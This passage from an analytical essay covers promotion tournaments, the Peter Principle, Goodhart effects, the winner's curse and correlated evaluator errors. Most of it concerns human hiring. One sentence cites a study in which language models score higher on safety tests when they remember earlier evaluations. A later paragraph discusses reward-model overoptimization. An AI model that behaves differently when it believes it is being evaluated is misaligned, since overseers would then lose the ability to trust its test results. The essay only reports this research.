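| 20 | 25.7% | 48.1% |

It is now best to stop after two stages, when the share is still 4.3%, and the original 10% is gone by the eighth. Most of the damage happens at the first screen, which lets through 27 clumsy insincere candidates. By the second screen, 13 or 14 of them have learned to be skilled, and they outnumber the original skilled ones. A lenient first stage therefore does more harm when candidates can learn from it.

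Sincere candidates can also learn, for instance, to mention their achievements and stop apologising. If they passed as often as skilled insincere candidates from the fourth stage onwards, the insincere share would settle at about 1.8%. Coaching everybody for interviews may be a cheap defence against insincere candidates, although it makes interviews less useful for telling candidates apart in other respects.

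No study in this literature measures whether insincere people learn faster from screening than sincere people, but there is evidence that some groups gain more than others. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, by Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, followed 7,031 applicants who took written tests and 2,060 who took performance tests, and found that white applicants improved more than Black or Hispanic applicants on several of the tests. We therefore can't safely assume that all groups learn equally, though a difference between ethnic groups isn't evidence about sincerity. For AI models, *Evaluation Faking* (2025) reports an average safety score of 64.3% for models given an explicit memory of earlier evaluations, against 26.5% in the baseline.

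What people learn matters as much as how fast they learn it. *Assessment Methods*, guidance from the US government's personnel office (OPM), warns that applicants can score high by "learning the test" without mastering the work. It notes that employers often make applicants wait between attempts, from three months to three years for ability tests. In *Retaking Employment Tests*, Van Iddekinge and Arnold found some evidence that retesting can change what the scores reflect, but they say research has yet to establish why.

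The best direct evidence suggests that repeated screening does not favour impression managers. In *Can I Retake It?*, Van Iddekinge, Morgeson and colleagues studied 403 employees who took a job-knowledge test for a promotion, and had performance data on all of them, including those who failed. Among candidates who took the test twice, the second score had a correlation of 0.38 with later job performance, compared with 0.27 for the first. Whatever these candidates learned between attempts did not make the test worse at picking good workers, and may have made it better. But studying for a job-knowledge test means studying the job, so a second attempt can reward real improvement. In the firm that judges its managers in meetings, candidates would mostly learn how to behave in meetings.

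## Promotion tournaments and performance after promotion

The pass rates in the three-type model were assumptions, but in a real firm they result from competition for a limited number of posts. Economists call this a promotion tournament, in which a firm ranks employees against each other and promotes those at the top.

### Why firms promote by rank

The standard theory comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. In their simplest case two employees compete, and each produces

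output = skill + luck

Skill is whatever an employee has built up through effort and training, at some personal sacrifice. Luck averages zero and nobody controls it. The firm fixes two salaries in advance and pays the higher one to whoever produces more, regardless of the margin.

Each employee keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more outweighs the gain in expected pay. At that point

cost of one more unit of output = (winner's salary − loser's salary) × g

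where g is the probability density of a tie in luck, which measures how often a small amount of extra output would decide the contest. Suppose each employee's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of £10,000. Then g is about 1 in 35,000, so a salary gap of about £35,000 makes an extra pound of output worth a pound to the employee who produces it. If luck varied twice as much, the gap would have to double, because effort would decide fewer contests.

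With the right gap between the winner's and loser's pay, employees who don't mind risk work as hard as they would if the firm paid each of them for what he produced. But two employees with the same cost of effort work equally hard, so luck alone decides which of them wins. Lazear and Rosen allow "luck" to include talent that takes years to show, in which case the winner is on average the more talented. Otherwise, both employees put in effort, but the firm learns nothing from the result about which one to promote.

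Firms rank people because it is often easier to tell who did better than by how much. Sales are easy to count, so salespeople typically earn commission, while executives, whose output is hard to measure, compete for promotion. Lazear and Rosen use this competition to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills surely have not tripled. They argue that the president's salary is a prize that makes people in junior posts work harder, regardless of how productive he is as president.

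The argument assumes that the employee who ranks first produced the most, but executives compete in tournaments because their output is hard to see. Suppose the judges see a manager's output plus whatever he adds by presenting it well. A manager who claims credit for £1,000 of a subordinate's work then improves his chance of promotion as much as one who produces another £1,000. At the £35,000 gap, that improvement is worth £1,000 to him and nothing to the firm. Widening the gap would make everyone work harder and also claim more credit.

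Ranking gives managers more reason to work on presentation than a fixed standard does. A rival's better slides lower a manager's chances in a ranking, so he has to keep up, whereas a manager who comfortably meets a fixed standard can ignore them. If all the candidates are equally good at presentation, their efforts cancel out and the firm just loses the time they spent. Otherwise, the better presenters win more often.

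Economists call time spent trying to sway a decision influence activity. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, traced it to managers' freedom to make decisions that affect employees who can't easily change jobs. He argued that a well-designed firm limits that freedom, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees and little to the firm. Christmas shifts are an obvious case for a rota, but a mechanical rule suits senior promotions much less, because the firm cares who gets the post and the rule would ignore what the judges know.

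### Several rounds and a large prize at the top

Rosen (1986), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, extended the theory to contests with several rounds, in which only the winners of one round enter the next. An early promotion brings a higher salary and the chance to compete for later promotions. That chance shrinks with each round and disappears in the final one.

Suppose eight equally matched managers compete over three rounds, and each win brings a raise of £20,000. Leaving aside the cost of effort, winning the first round is worth £35,000, which includes the raise, an even chance of a second and a one-in-four chance of a third. Winning the second round is worth £30,000 and winning the last only £20,000, so people try less hard as they rise. If the firm instead offers raises of £17,500, £17,500 and £35,000, winning is worth £35,000 in every round. Rosen concluded that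 firms have to put an extra share of the prize money at the top, or senior people will stop trying as hard. In a working paper of the same name the year before, Rosen compared this to making the ladder look longer to those already high up on it.

In the six-level firm, the reward for impressing the judges therefore doesn't shrink near the top. Rosen described such contests as promoting the survival of the fittest, which in his model means the ablest, but the six-level firm would select partly for skill at talking.

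In Lazear and Rosen's model, employees cannot choose how much luck affects their results. They note in a footnote that this matters when workers dislike risk, because such workers tend to be too cautious. Ambitious managers may instead take too much risk. Suppose ten equally able managers compete for one post, and their results follow the same bell curve. Each has a 10% chance. If one of them takes on riskier projects that double the spread of his results without improving their average, his chance rises to about 24%. He is no better at managing, and if he wins, the firm gets a leader who gambles. Taking such risks is also a form of evaluation-passing skill, although it involves no charm and the judges see his results accurately.

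### Why performance falls after promotion

In a satirical 1969 book, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull proposed the Peter Principle, that "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence." Employees often do worse after promotion than before it. The economist Edward Lazear argued that this can happen even when firms promote the right people. In an example from Lazear (2003), a paper also called *The Peter Principle*, a firm promotes anyone who tosses three heads in a row. One employee in eight succeeds, and when those promoted try again, seven in eight do worse.

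In his model, an employee's performance in any period is the sum of a permanent ability and a temporary component, which could be luck or measurement error. The firm sees only the sum and promotes everyone above some bar. Those promoted tend to have both high ability and good luck. They keep the ability after promotion, but their luck returns to its average of zero, so their performance falls on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In selection it is the regressional Goodhart effect, in which choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error.

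A firm that understands this sets a higher bar for promotion. In Lazear's example, ability and luck vary equally, and an employee suits the senior job if his ability is at least 2, which is two standard deviations above average. Since half of any unusual score is luck on average, an employee who scores 2 has an expected ability of only 1, and the firm needs to require a score of about 4. About one employee in 430 reaches that. By the same arithmetic, those promoted average about 4.4 before promotion and 2.2 afterwards, which is still good enough for the senior job. When Lazear cut the standard deviation of luck to a tenth of that of ability, the bar dropped to just above 2.

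Employees who missed promotion were unlucky on average, so their performance should rise afterwards. This separates luck from another explanation, that people work less hard once the tournament is over because they have less reason to. In that case, winners and losers should both do worse. Lazear warns that the comparison is difficult in practice. Academics who are refused tenure, for example, move to other universities, where the colleagues and facilities may be worse.

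Lazear also has a version in which talent for a particular job replaces temporary luck, so a good professor may not make a good dean. Each promotion selects people with a talent for the job they are leaving, and they start the next job with average talent for it. Those who are talented at the new job are promoted again and the rest stay, so at every level the long-serving people are worse at their jobs than the new arrivals. This reproduces Peter and Hull's claim even though the firm has made the best promotion decisions it could.

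Lazear supports his view that these promotions are not mistakes by pointing out that firms rarely reverse them. He argues that a firm that had promoted the wrong person would want to demote or dismiss him. But a firm may put up with a mistake because demotion humiliates people and embarrasses whoever promoted them. In the six-level firm, the judges who promoted a good talker would mostly still see him in meetings, where he would continue to do well, so they might never learn that anything was wrong.

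The two explanations also call for different remedies. A firm can reduce the effect of luck by waiting longer before it promotes anyone. In another of Lazear's examples, waiting a second period would reveal each employee's ability exactly, but would yield only slightly more output per employee than deciding early (3.004 units against 3.000). The advantage of waiting grows as luck becomes more variable. Waiting does not remove the effect of a talent for meetings, which, unlike luck, does not average out over time.

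An appendix to Lazear's paper describes something closer to impression management. If employees know their own ability and the firm does not, those who would gain from promotion work too hard beforehand, to persuade the firm that they are abler than they are. Some of those who would lose by promotion work too little, to avoid getting the job. The most and least able put in little extra effort, because it wouldn't change the outcome for them. Once the decision has been made, those promoted no longer need to impress the firm, so their performance would fall because they work less hard as well as through luck.

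### What happened when firms promoted their best salespeople

Benson, Li and Shue (2019) point out in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* that most of Peter and Hull's book is about a simpler problem than luck, which is that firms promote people who excel at their current jobs with little regard for whether they can manage. Benson and colleagues tested this on salespeople, whose performance is unusually easy to measure, using data from a company that sells software for calculating sales pay. The data covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers.

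It is hard to measure how good a manager is, since one who inherits a strong team will have high sales regardless of skill. Because salespeople change managers, Benson and colleagues could compare each worker's sales under one manager with the same worker's sales under others, adjusting for the worker's experience and for conditions at the firm that month. If people generally sell more when they join a manager's team and less when they leave it, they credit the manager. This measure, which they call manager value added, is noisy because sales vary so much, but it doesn't rise just because a manager was given good salespeople.

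Firms preferred to promote workers who sold more. A worker with twice the sales of an otherwise similar colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month, though doubling sales moves a worker only from the middle of the firm's sales ranking to about the 67th percentile. Rank also mattered, as tournament theory predicts. With sales held constant, being the top seller on a team added 0.66 percentage points to the monthly chance of promotion, which averaged 0.23%.

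Among those promoted, better salespeople made worse managers. A manager who had sold twice as much as another before promotion lowered each subordinate's sales by about 6% relative to the other. The estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual standards. It is also open to objection because it covers only people the firm chose to promote. Someone promoted despite poor sales probably had another strength, such as an obvious gift for running a team, which someone with excellent sales would not have needed. Poor salespeople could therefore look like better managers in this group even if selling well did not make anyone a worse manager.

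Benson and colleagues dealt with this by studying workers who were only just promoted. In months when a firm promotes many workers, some get through who would have missed out in a leaner month. The researchers compared such months with others, leaving each worker's own team out of the count, to estimate how good these borderline managers were. If a firm cared only about management, its borderline choices should be about equally good whatever their sales records. Instead, borderline managers from the bottom third of the sales ranking raised their subordinates' sales well above what an average manager achieved, and those from the top third lowered them well below it. The estimate for the bottom third is imprecise, but so large a gap across the three groups would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004). The firms had evidently accepted less managerial ability from people who sold a lot.

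Luck doesn't explain this result. In Lazear's model, the best performers lose some of their advantage after promotion but remain the best candidates on average, so strong sales should still predict better management. In these data, strong sales predicted worse management. The pattern was, if anything, slightly stronger among managers who took over teams they had never belonged to, which rules out the explanation that a whole team had a good year and then fell back.

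Benson and colleagues predicted how well each worker would manage from their sales record, experience of working with colleagues and length of service, then compared the workers whom firms promoted with the teammates they passed over. The average teammate would have managed slightly better than the person promoted, so firms would have done slightly better by choosing at random within the team. Promoting the teammate with the best prediction would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%.

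### Whether the firms were making a mistake

Benson and colleagues do not conclude that firms were foolish. The 30% figure leaves out what a firm would lose if its salespeople no longer believed that selling led to promotion. A firm might knowingly accept worse managers to keep everybody else selling. That policy would make sense if the incentive were valuable enough to make up for the 30%.

They have some evidence that firms do weigh the two. Bad managers do more damage when they have more people under them, and firms whose average team was twice as large put almost 30% less weight on sales. Firms where commission and bonuses made up more of people's pay also relied less on sales, presumably because their staff already had a reason to sell. These are comparisons between firms that may differ in other ways, and the data on pay are patchy.

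Benson and colleagues also looked at the teammates of each newly promoted manager, comparing people with the same sales and the same rank in their teams. Those who had outsold the person promoted were 23 percentage points less likely to be with the firm a year later. Those of them who stayed sold less for about three months and then recovered. So a firm that promotes for managerial promise will lose some of its best salespeople. None of this shows that the incentive is worth 30%, and a firm could behave in all these ways while still putting too much weight on sales.

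Salespeople who shared credit with more colleagues also seemed to become better managers, but firms were, if anything, less likely to promote them than others with the same sales. Those who always sold alone were more likely to be promoted but did worse as managers. Benson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the link between collaboration and good management became statistically insignificant when they looked only at borderline promotions.

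If a firm began promoting people for collaboration, collaboration might soon stop predicting who would manage well, because salespeople could trade credits with colleagues who had done no work on their sales. Benson and colleagues suggest that this may be why firms stick to sales, which are harder to fake and closer to what the firm wants. Published sales totals also give employees less to gain by lobbying their superiors, which is Milgrom's argument for limiting discretion. Sales are still a poor measure of management ability, but collaboration may be a better one only while nobody is trying to do well on it.

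### Skill, luck and skill at being promoted

A tournament can select for skill at the current job, for luck, or for skill at being promoted. Any of these can leave a firm with disappointing managers, but the later outcomes should differ.

| What won the promotion | Performance in the new job | Chance of another promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the old job | Good if the new job needs the same skill, otherwise ordinary or poor | Falls if the new job goes badly and the judges can see it |
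| Luck | Falls back to the person's usual standard | No better than that of anyone equally able |
| Skill at being promoted | Ordinary, though it may look good to the judges | Raised again, if the next judges are impressed by the same things |

Skill at getting promoted is the only skill sure to help at every stage. An excellent salesman who manages badly will tend to stop rising. In Peter and Hull's account, this is how hierarchies fill up with people stuck in the wrong jobs. A good talker, however, could rise through all six levels even if his teams did no better than anyone else's.

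The sales study shows that firms select for skill at the present job, and that this can do harm. Luck must have played some part, since a good territory or one large order can lift a year's sales, but luck alone could not have made the top sellers worse managers than the others. The study does not test whether firms also select for skill at getting promoted, because Benson and colleagues had no record of how salespeople behaved towards the people who decided on promotions, or of what those people thought of them. Some of the top sellers may well have been good at persuading their bosses as well as their customers. But their sales were real and their firms could count them, so the study would have had the same result even if all of them had been sincere.

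The study also covers only one step, from selling to managing salespeople, so it can't show whether any type of person becomes more common over a series of promotions. Finding out would require following the same managers to the next promotion and recording both their superiors' opinions of them and their teams' performance. If managers whose teams did badly kept rising because their superiors liked them, that would be evidence of skill at being promoted. If they mostly stayed where they were, that would fit the Peter Principle.

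## Why high scores overstate quality: regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Lazear's firm had to require a score of 4 from employees who needed an ability of only 2, because on average half of any unusual score was luck. This problem, which arises whenever someone selects by an imperfect measure, is one form of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

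*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of Goodhart effect. Lazear's firm faced the regressional kind. In the extremal kind, extreme values of the measure occur in circumstances where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. The causal kind arises when an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. The adversarial kind arises when people with their own aims exploit the measure, as in the possibly untrue story that Indians bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so a screen can produce them without changing any candidate.

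### How much of a high score is quality

Suppose that

score = quality + error

where both parts follow bell curves, the error averages zero, and the size of the error has nothing to do with quality. Count quality from the average candidate, so that average quality is also zero. If quality and error vary equally, as in Lazear's example, nothing distinguishes them except their names, and so each accounts on average for half of any score.

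The same argument works when they vary unequally. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. If quality has three times the variance of error, we can treat it as the sum of three independent pieces, each with the same variance as the error. The score then has four interchangeable pieces, each accounting on average for a quarter of it, and three of them belong to quality. In general:

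expected quality = average quality + (variance of quality ÷ total variance) × (score − average score)

When both standard deviations are 1, the top 1% of candidates by score average about 3.8 on the score and 1.9 on quality. If the firm could see quality directly and chose the top 1% by that, they would average 2.7. The people it chose are therefore worse than they looked and worse than the best people available. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, advises "just use Bayes" for regressional effects, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant call them unavoidable. Both are right, because the firm can use the formula above, which follows from Bayes' rule, to expect 1.9 instead of 3.8, but it would need a better measure to raise the 1.9 to 2.7.

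High scores overstate quality even when nobody deceives anyone or is good at interviews. A stricter cut still selects better candidates on average, because each extra point of score raises expected quality by half a point, however high the score.

The correlation between score and quality does collapse among those chosen. In the same example it is 0.71 across all candidates, 0.38 within the top 10% and 0.30 within the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with bell curves this correlation goes to zero as the cut gets stricter, though extremely slowly. A firm that compared its recruits' interview scores with their later work could easily conclude that its interviews were worthless, even though they had kept worse candidates out. It therefore mattered that Van Iddekinge and colleagues, in their study of employees retaking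 a job-knowledge test, had performance data on those who failed.

The formula assumes that error is unrelated to quality, and it may not be. Weak managers may put more work into presentation, or strong ones may undersell themselves. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the result to such cases. If a is the variance of quality, b the variance of error and c their covariance (negative when better candidates tend to have lower errors), the share of a very high score that reflects quality is

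(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

When quality varies more than error, this share is always positive, so strict selection still finds good people. If error varies more, the share can turn negative, but only in a firm whose worst managers tend to be by far its best talkers. For example, if error has twice the spread of quality and a correlation of −0.75 with it, each extra point of score lowers expected quality by a quarter of a point, and the firm would do better to hire at random.

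### The winner's curse

At an auction for drilling rights, each bidder estimates what the oil is worth. The highest bidder has usually overestimated it, and so tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the problem isn't limited to auctions. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average.

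If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks it will be disappointed by that much on average. The disappointment grows with more options, to about 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. It shrinks when the options differ in true value. If the three true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original simulation contained an error and put the disappointment at one unit apart at only 0.22.

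The disappointment is the winner's average error, which is the regressional effect again. Smith and Winkler recommend the same remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism": pulling each estimate towards the prior expectation. If every candidate's score is equally reliable, this changes what the firm expects but not whom it picks. If some scores are more reliable than others, it can also change the choice. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A candidate who scored 2 in a single hurried interview, with an error variance of 1, has an expected quality of 1. One who scored 1.5 after a careful assessment, with an error variance of 0.25, has an expected quality of 1.2 and is the better choice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method of this sort for experiments, which adjusts some results more than others.

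### When a stricter cut finds a different kind of candidate

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways extremal effects arise. First, people may have learned the relation between measure and goal from ordinary cases, and it may be only roughly right outside them. A firm might notice that recruits who answer confidently tend to be competent, then pick the most confident of a thousand applicants, though it has never employed anyone that confident. Second, the relation itself may change at some point. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the damage from a storm no longer matches the reading.

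A change in who the candidates are has the same effect. Suppose 99% of candidates are sincere, and their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are manipulators, who have worked out what the evaluators like. Their scores have the same spread but a mean of 1.5.

Suppose, as before, that half of any sincere candidate's score is quality. The average quality of those chosen then depends on how manipulators' scores relate to their quality. Manipulation might add 1.5 points to an otherwise ordinary score, so that better manipulators still score higher than worse ones. Or manipulators' scores might have nothing to do with their quality. The table covers both cases, and in both the average manipulator is as good as the average sincere candidate.

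| Score needed | Candidates who pass | Manipulators among them | Average quality if manipulation adds to an ordinary score | Average quality if manipulators' scores are unrelated to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 16% | 4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 12% | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 33% | 1.42 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.009% | 66% | 1.65 | 0.71 |

Each extra point of score multiplies the odds that a candidate is a manipulator by about 4.5. At a score of 3.8, manipulators and sincere candidates are equally common, although sincere candidates outnumber manipulators 99 to 1 in the pool. With a cut of 4, most recruits would therefore be manipulators. But a firm that had used a cut of 1 and checked its recruits would have found 96% of them sincere, and might reasonably expect a cut of 4 to be safer still.

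Manipulators take over equally fast in both cases, but the strong claim that more screening yields worse people holds in only one. When manipulation adds a bonus to an ordinary score, a stricter cut always helps, though less than it would in a pool without manipulators, where candidates scoring above 4 would have an average quality of 2.1. When manipulators' scores are unrelated to quality, the best cut is between 2.6 and 2.7, which about one candidate in 190 passes. Stricter cuts than that lower average quality, and a strict enough cut would do no better than choosing at random. It would do worse than random if manipulators were also worse than average at the job.

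The same arithmetic applies to any group whose scores overstate its quality, not just manipulators. Honest graduates of a school that drills its pupils in interviews are one example. A group can also be overrepresented among top scorers without having a higher average. Suppose that 1% of candidates have the same average score as the rest but twice the standard deviation, perhaps because they take large risks, like the gambler in the promotion tournament. They make up 7% of candidates scoring above 2, 33% of those above 3 and 88% of those above 4. Denrell and Liu (2012) make this point in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

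Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, applied similar reasoning to forecasters and showed that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge commercial hit, can be a sign of poor judgement. A manager who predicts a hit every year will be right when one arrives, whereas a careful manager will seldom have predicted it. Yet the people who predicted the hit get promoted and become rich and famous.

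### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

How far stricter selection keeps improving quality also depends on how common very large errors are. Errors that follow a bell curve are light-tailed, and very large ones are extremely rare. Fewer than 1% of those above four standard deviations also exceed five. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. If that chance is inversely proportional to the cube of the size, for instance, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5.

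In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain why the shapes of the distributions of quality and error matter. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of quality and error, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score is 8, an even split is most likely. A quality of 4 with an error of 4 is about nine million times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 8. Now suppose instead that quality and error both have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the likelihood of a value x is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + x⁴). A quality of 0 with an error of 8 is then about 16 times as likely as 4 of each. With heavy tails, a very high score comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, usually whichever has the heavier tail.

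*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a selector who accepts everyone above some score and keeps raising that score. It assumes that quality and error are independent. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the paper proves that the expected quality of those accepted rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, their expected quality eventually falls back to the average of the whole pool. The paper calls this catastrophic, but it means that extreme selection does no better or worse than picking people at random. The hopeful column of the manipulator table belongs to the light-tailed case, because a bonus of 1.5 points for one candidate in a hundred is an error of limited size that is independent of quality.

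Moderate selection can still work well when errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated an example in which quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so its likelihood falls as a fixed power of its size. As the cut got stricter, the quality of those chosen rose at first, then dropped sharply to the level of no selection. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a similar rise and fall in the average skill of survivors, using a model in which performance is skill plus noise and skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

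From their power-law case El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how choosy a selector should be:

smallest safe fraction to select = √(1 ÷ correlation² − 1)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with quality would justify selection no stricter than about the top half, and that picking the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures should not guide hiring, because they assume small errors and a ceiling on quality. At 0.38, the correlation between the retaken job-knowledge test and later performance, the formula gives a meaningless fraction above 100%. The results also change when quality, like the error, follows a power law. In an example where quality had a thinner tail than the error, the harm began only when the selector took about one candidate in four million. When quality had the thicker tail, the measure remained excellent at any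 degree of selection.

Heavy tails also require a measure that can have very large errors. An interviewer who rates candidates from 1 to 5 cannot be wrong by more than four points. Sales totals and investment returns have no such limit, and one enormous order can put a mediocre salesman at the top of the list. A firm could cap the credit for any single order, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this causes problems where the extremes are real. A trader whose rewards stop at some limit has no reason to care about huge gains or losses.

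All these results may not hold if errors are larger for some candidates than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which everyone's score is right on average and no error is heavy-tailed. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Evaluators judge anyone more than one standard deviation from the average perfectly, but their errors for everyone in between have a standard deviation of 2. With a cut of 3, about 97% of those who pass are lucky members of this middle group, and the average quality of those chosen is 0.34, compared with 0.74 for a cut of 1. The better people in the middle group need less luck to pass, so they make up most of those chosen when the cut is much stricter. The average therefore slowly rises again, but never above 1. Kwa and colleagues instead put the limit at zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a worse case, in which large errors are heavy-tailed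 and go mainly to the worst candidates. Strict selection then drives quality to its minimum. This happens faster with thinner tails, because an enormous error is then stronger evidence of a very bad candidate.

A review posted below Thomas and Kwa's essay objects that independence is implausible. The reviewer argues that measures usually fail because they behave differently in different circumstances, which is nothing like random noise. For example, a clever enough proposal can manipulate the expert judging it. On this view, the extremal effect is the main danger and the theorems about tails describe a minor one.

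The little direct evidence concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues tested two of them on thousands of texts and also searched for texts that would get extremely high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the search found no extreme ones. Their theorems imply that optimising hard for such scores should be safe if error and quality are independent. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had found that optimising against a reward model eventually lowers the true quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and quality are not independent, though they allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

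## Several evaluations that share the same errors

Averaging several evaluations reduces chance error, which differs from one evaluation to the next. If one interviewer is in a bad mood and another in a good one, the two moods will partly cancel. Averaging does not remove shared error, a mistake that several evaluators make about the same candidate for the same reason. If ten judges all overrate a candidate because he talks well in meetings, their average score will be too high as well.

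### How much extra evaluators help

Suppose each evaluator forms an impression

impression = Q + S + e

where Q is the candidate's quality, S is presentation skill and e is chance error. The candidate brings the same Q and S to every evaluator, while e is new each time. All three follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and none is related to the others. The firm averages the impressions of k evaluators and chooses the top 1% of candidates.

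Averaging leaves Q and S alone but cuts the variance of chance error to 1/k, so the variance of the average impression is

V = 1 + 1 + 1/k = 2 + 1/k

The top 1% of any bell curve lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen candidates have an average impression of 2.67 × √V. Quality accounts for a share 1/V of that, by the formula for the regressional effect. Therefore

mean quality of the chosen = 2.67 × √V ÷ V = 2.67 ÷ √V

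Presentation skill has the same variance as quality and counts equally in the impression, so its mean among the chosen is the same.

If each evaluator instead responded independently to a candidate's presentation, S would also be new each time. Its variance would then shrink along with that of e, and V would be 1 + 2/k.

| Evaluators | Mean quality of the chosen (and mean presentation skill) | Mean quality if presentation swayed each evaluator independently | Correlation of quality and presentation skill among the chosen, when S is shared |
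|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.88 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 2.18 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 2.43 | −0.75 |
| No limit | 1.88 | 2.67 | −0.82 |

Adding evaluators never makes the firm's choices worse in this model, which counts against the strong form of the claim about repeated screening. But the gains soon shrink. Four evaluators raise the firm's result from 1.54 to 1.78, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 1.88. If their errors were independent, a large enough panel would do as well as a firm that could see quality directly. As evaluators are added, the chosen candidates also improve as presenters at exactly the same rate as they improve as managers.

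The ceiling depends on how much presentation skill varies. It would be 2.38 if presentation skill had half the standard deviation of quality, and 1.19 if it had twice the standard deviation.

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent evaluators a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey sampling:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

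Here ρ is the average correlation between two evaluators' errors. In the model, each evaluator's error is S + e and half of its variance is shared, so ρ is 0.5. Four evaluators are then worth 1.6 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two independent evaluators. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, write that the upper bounds on the information dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low."

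### Why the smoothest survivors are often the weakest

Quality and presentation skill are unrelated among the applicants, but the last column of the table shows that they are negatively related among those chosen. This is because applicants who present badly need higher quality to get in than those who present brilliantly.

The figure of −0.82 comes from looking at the sum Q + S and the difference Q − S. With many evaluators, chance error disappears and the firm selects on the sum alone. Before selection, the sum and the difference each have a variance of 2. Choosing the top 1% squeezes the variance of the sum to 0.19 but leaves that of the difference at 2, because the two are independent. The correlation between Q and S is then

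(variance of sum − variance of difference) ÷ (variance of sum + variance of difference) = (0.19 − 2) ÷ (0.19 + 2) = −0.82

In this top 1%, a candidate whose presentation skill is 3 has an expected quality of about 1.0, and one whose presentation skill is 1 has an expected quality of about 2.6, both above the average for all applicants. A board choosing between two finalists who made equally good impressions over many meetings should prefer the less polished one, if it can tell polish from quality.

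Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated milder selection. When they kept the half of applicants with the highest total score on two uncorrelated tests, the correlation between the tests among those selected was −0.47. When the correlation was 0.50 among all applicants, it was 0.05 among those selected.

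This makes it risky to generalise from people who have already been promoted. Even if a firm's charming directors were its worst managers, charm might still be unrelated to bad management among people in general. The same effect might explain part of the contrast between the good and bad ratings that Babiak and colleagues found among managers with high psychopathy scores.

### Averaging or a cut at every stage

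In the six-level firm, each stage drops candidates before the next evaluator sees them, so the firm does not average its evaluators' impressions. Suppose four evaluators work one after another with the same pass mark, set so that 1% of candidates pass all four. The mean quality of the survivors is about 1.71, a little below the 1.78 from averaging, because one bad day can eliminate a candidate whom the other three evaluators would have liked. Mean presentation skill is also 1.71, so neither design reduces the shared error.

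Employers select in stages to reduce the amount of testing. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006), in *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection*, say that giving every test to every candidate is clearly best for accuracy but often infeasible. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* summarises work by Ock and Oswald (2018) that reached much the same view. In the model, averaging four impressions of each of 1,000 candidates takes 4,000 interviews, while a series of cuts takes about 1,100 because only about 65 people remain after the first cut. A single round of 1,000 interviews gives a mean quality of 1.54, and the extra hundred or so interviews provide most of the improvement that averaging offers.

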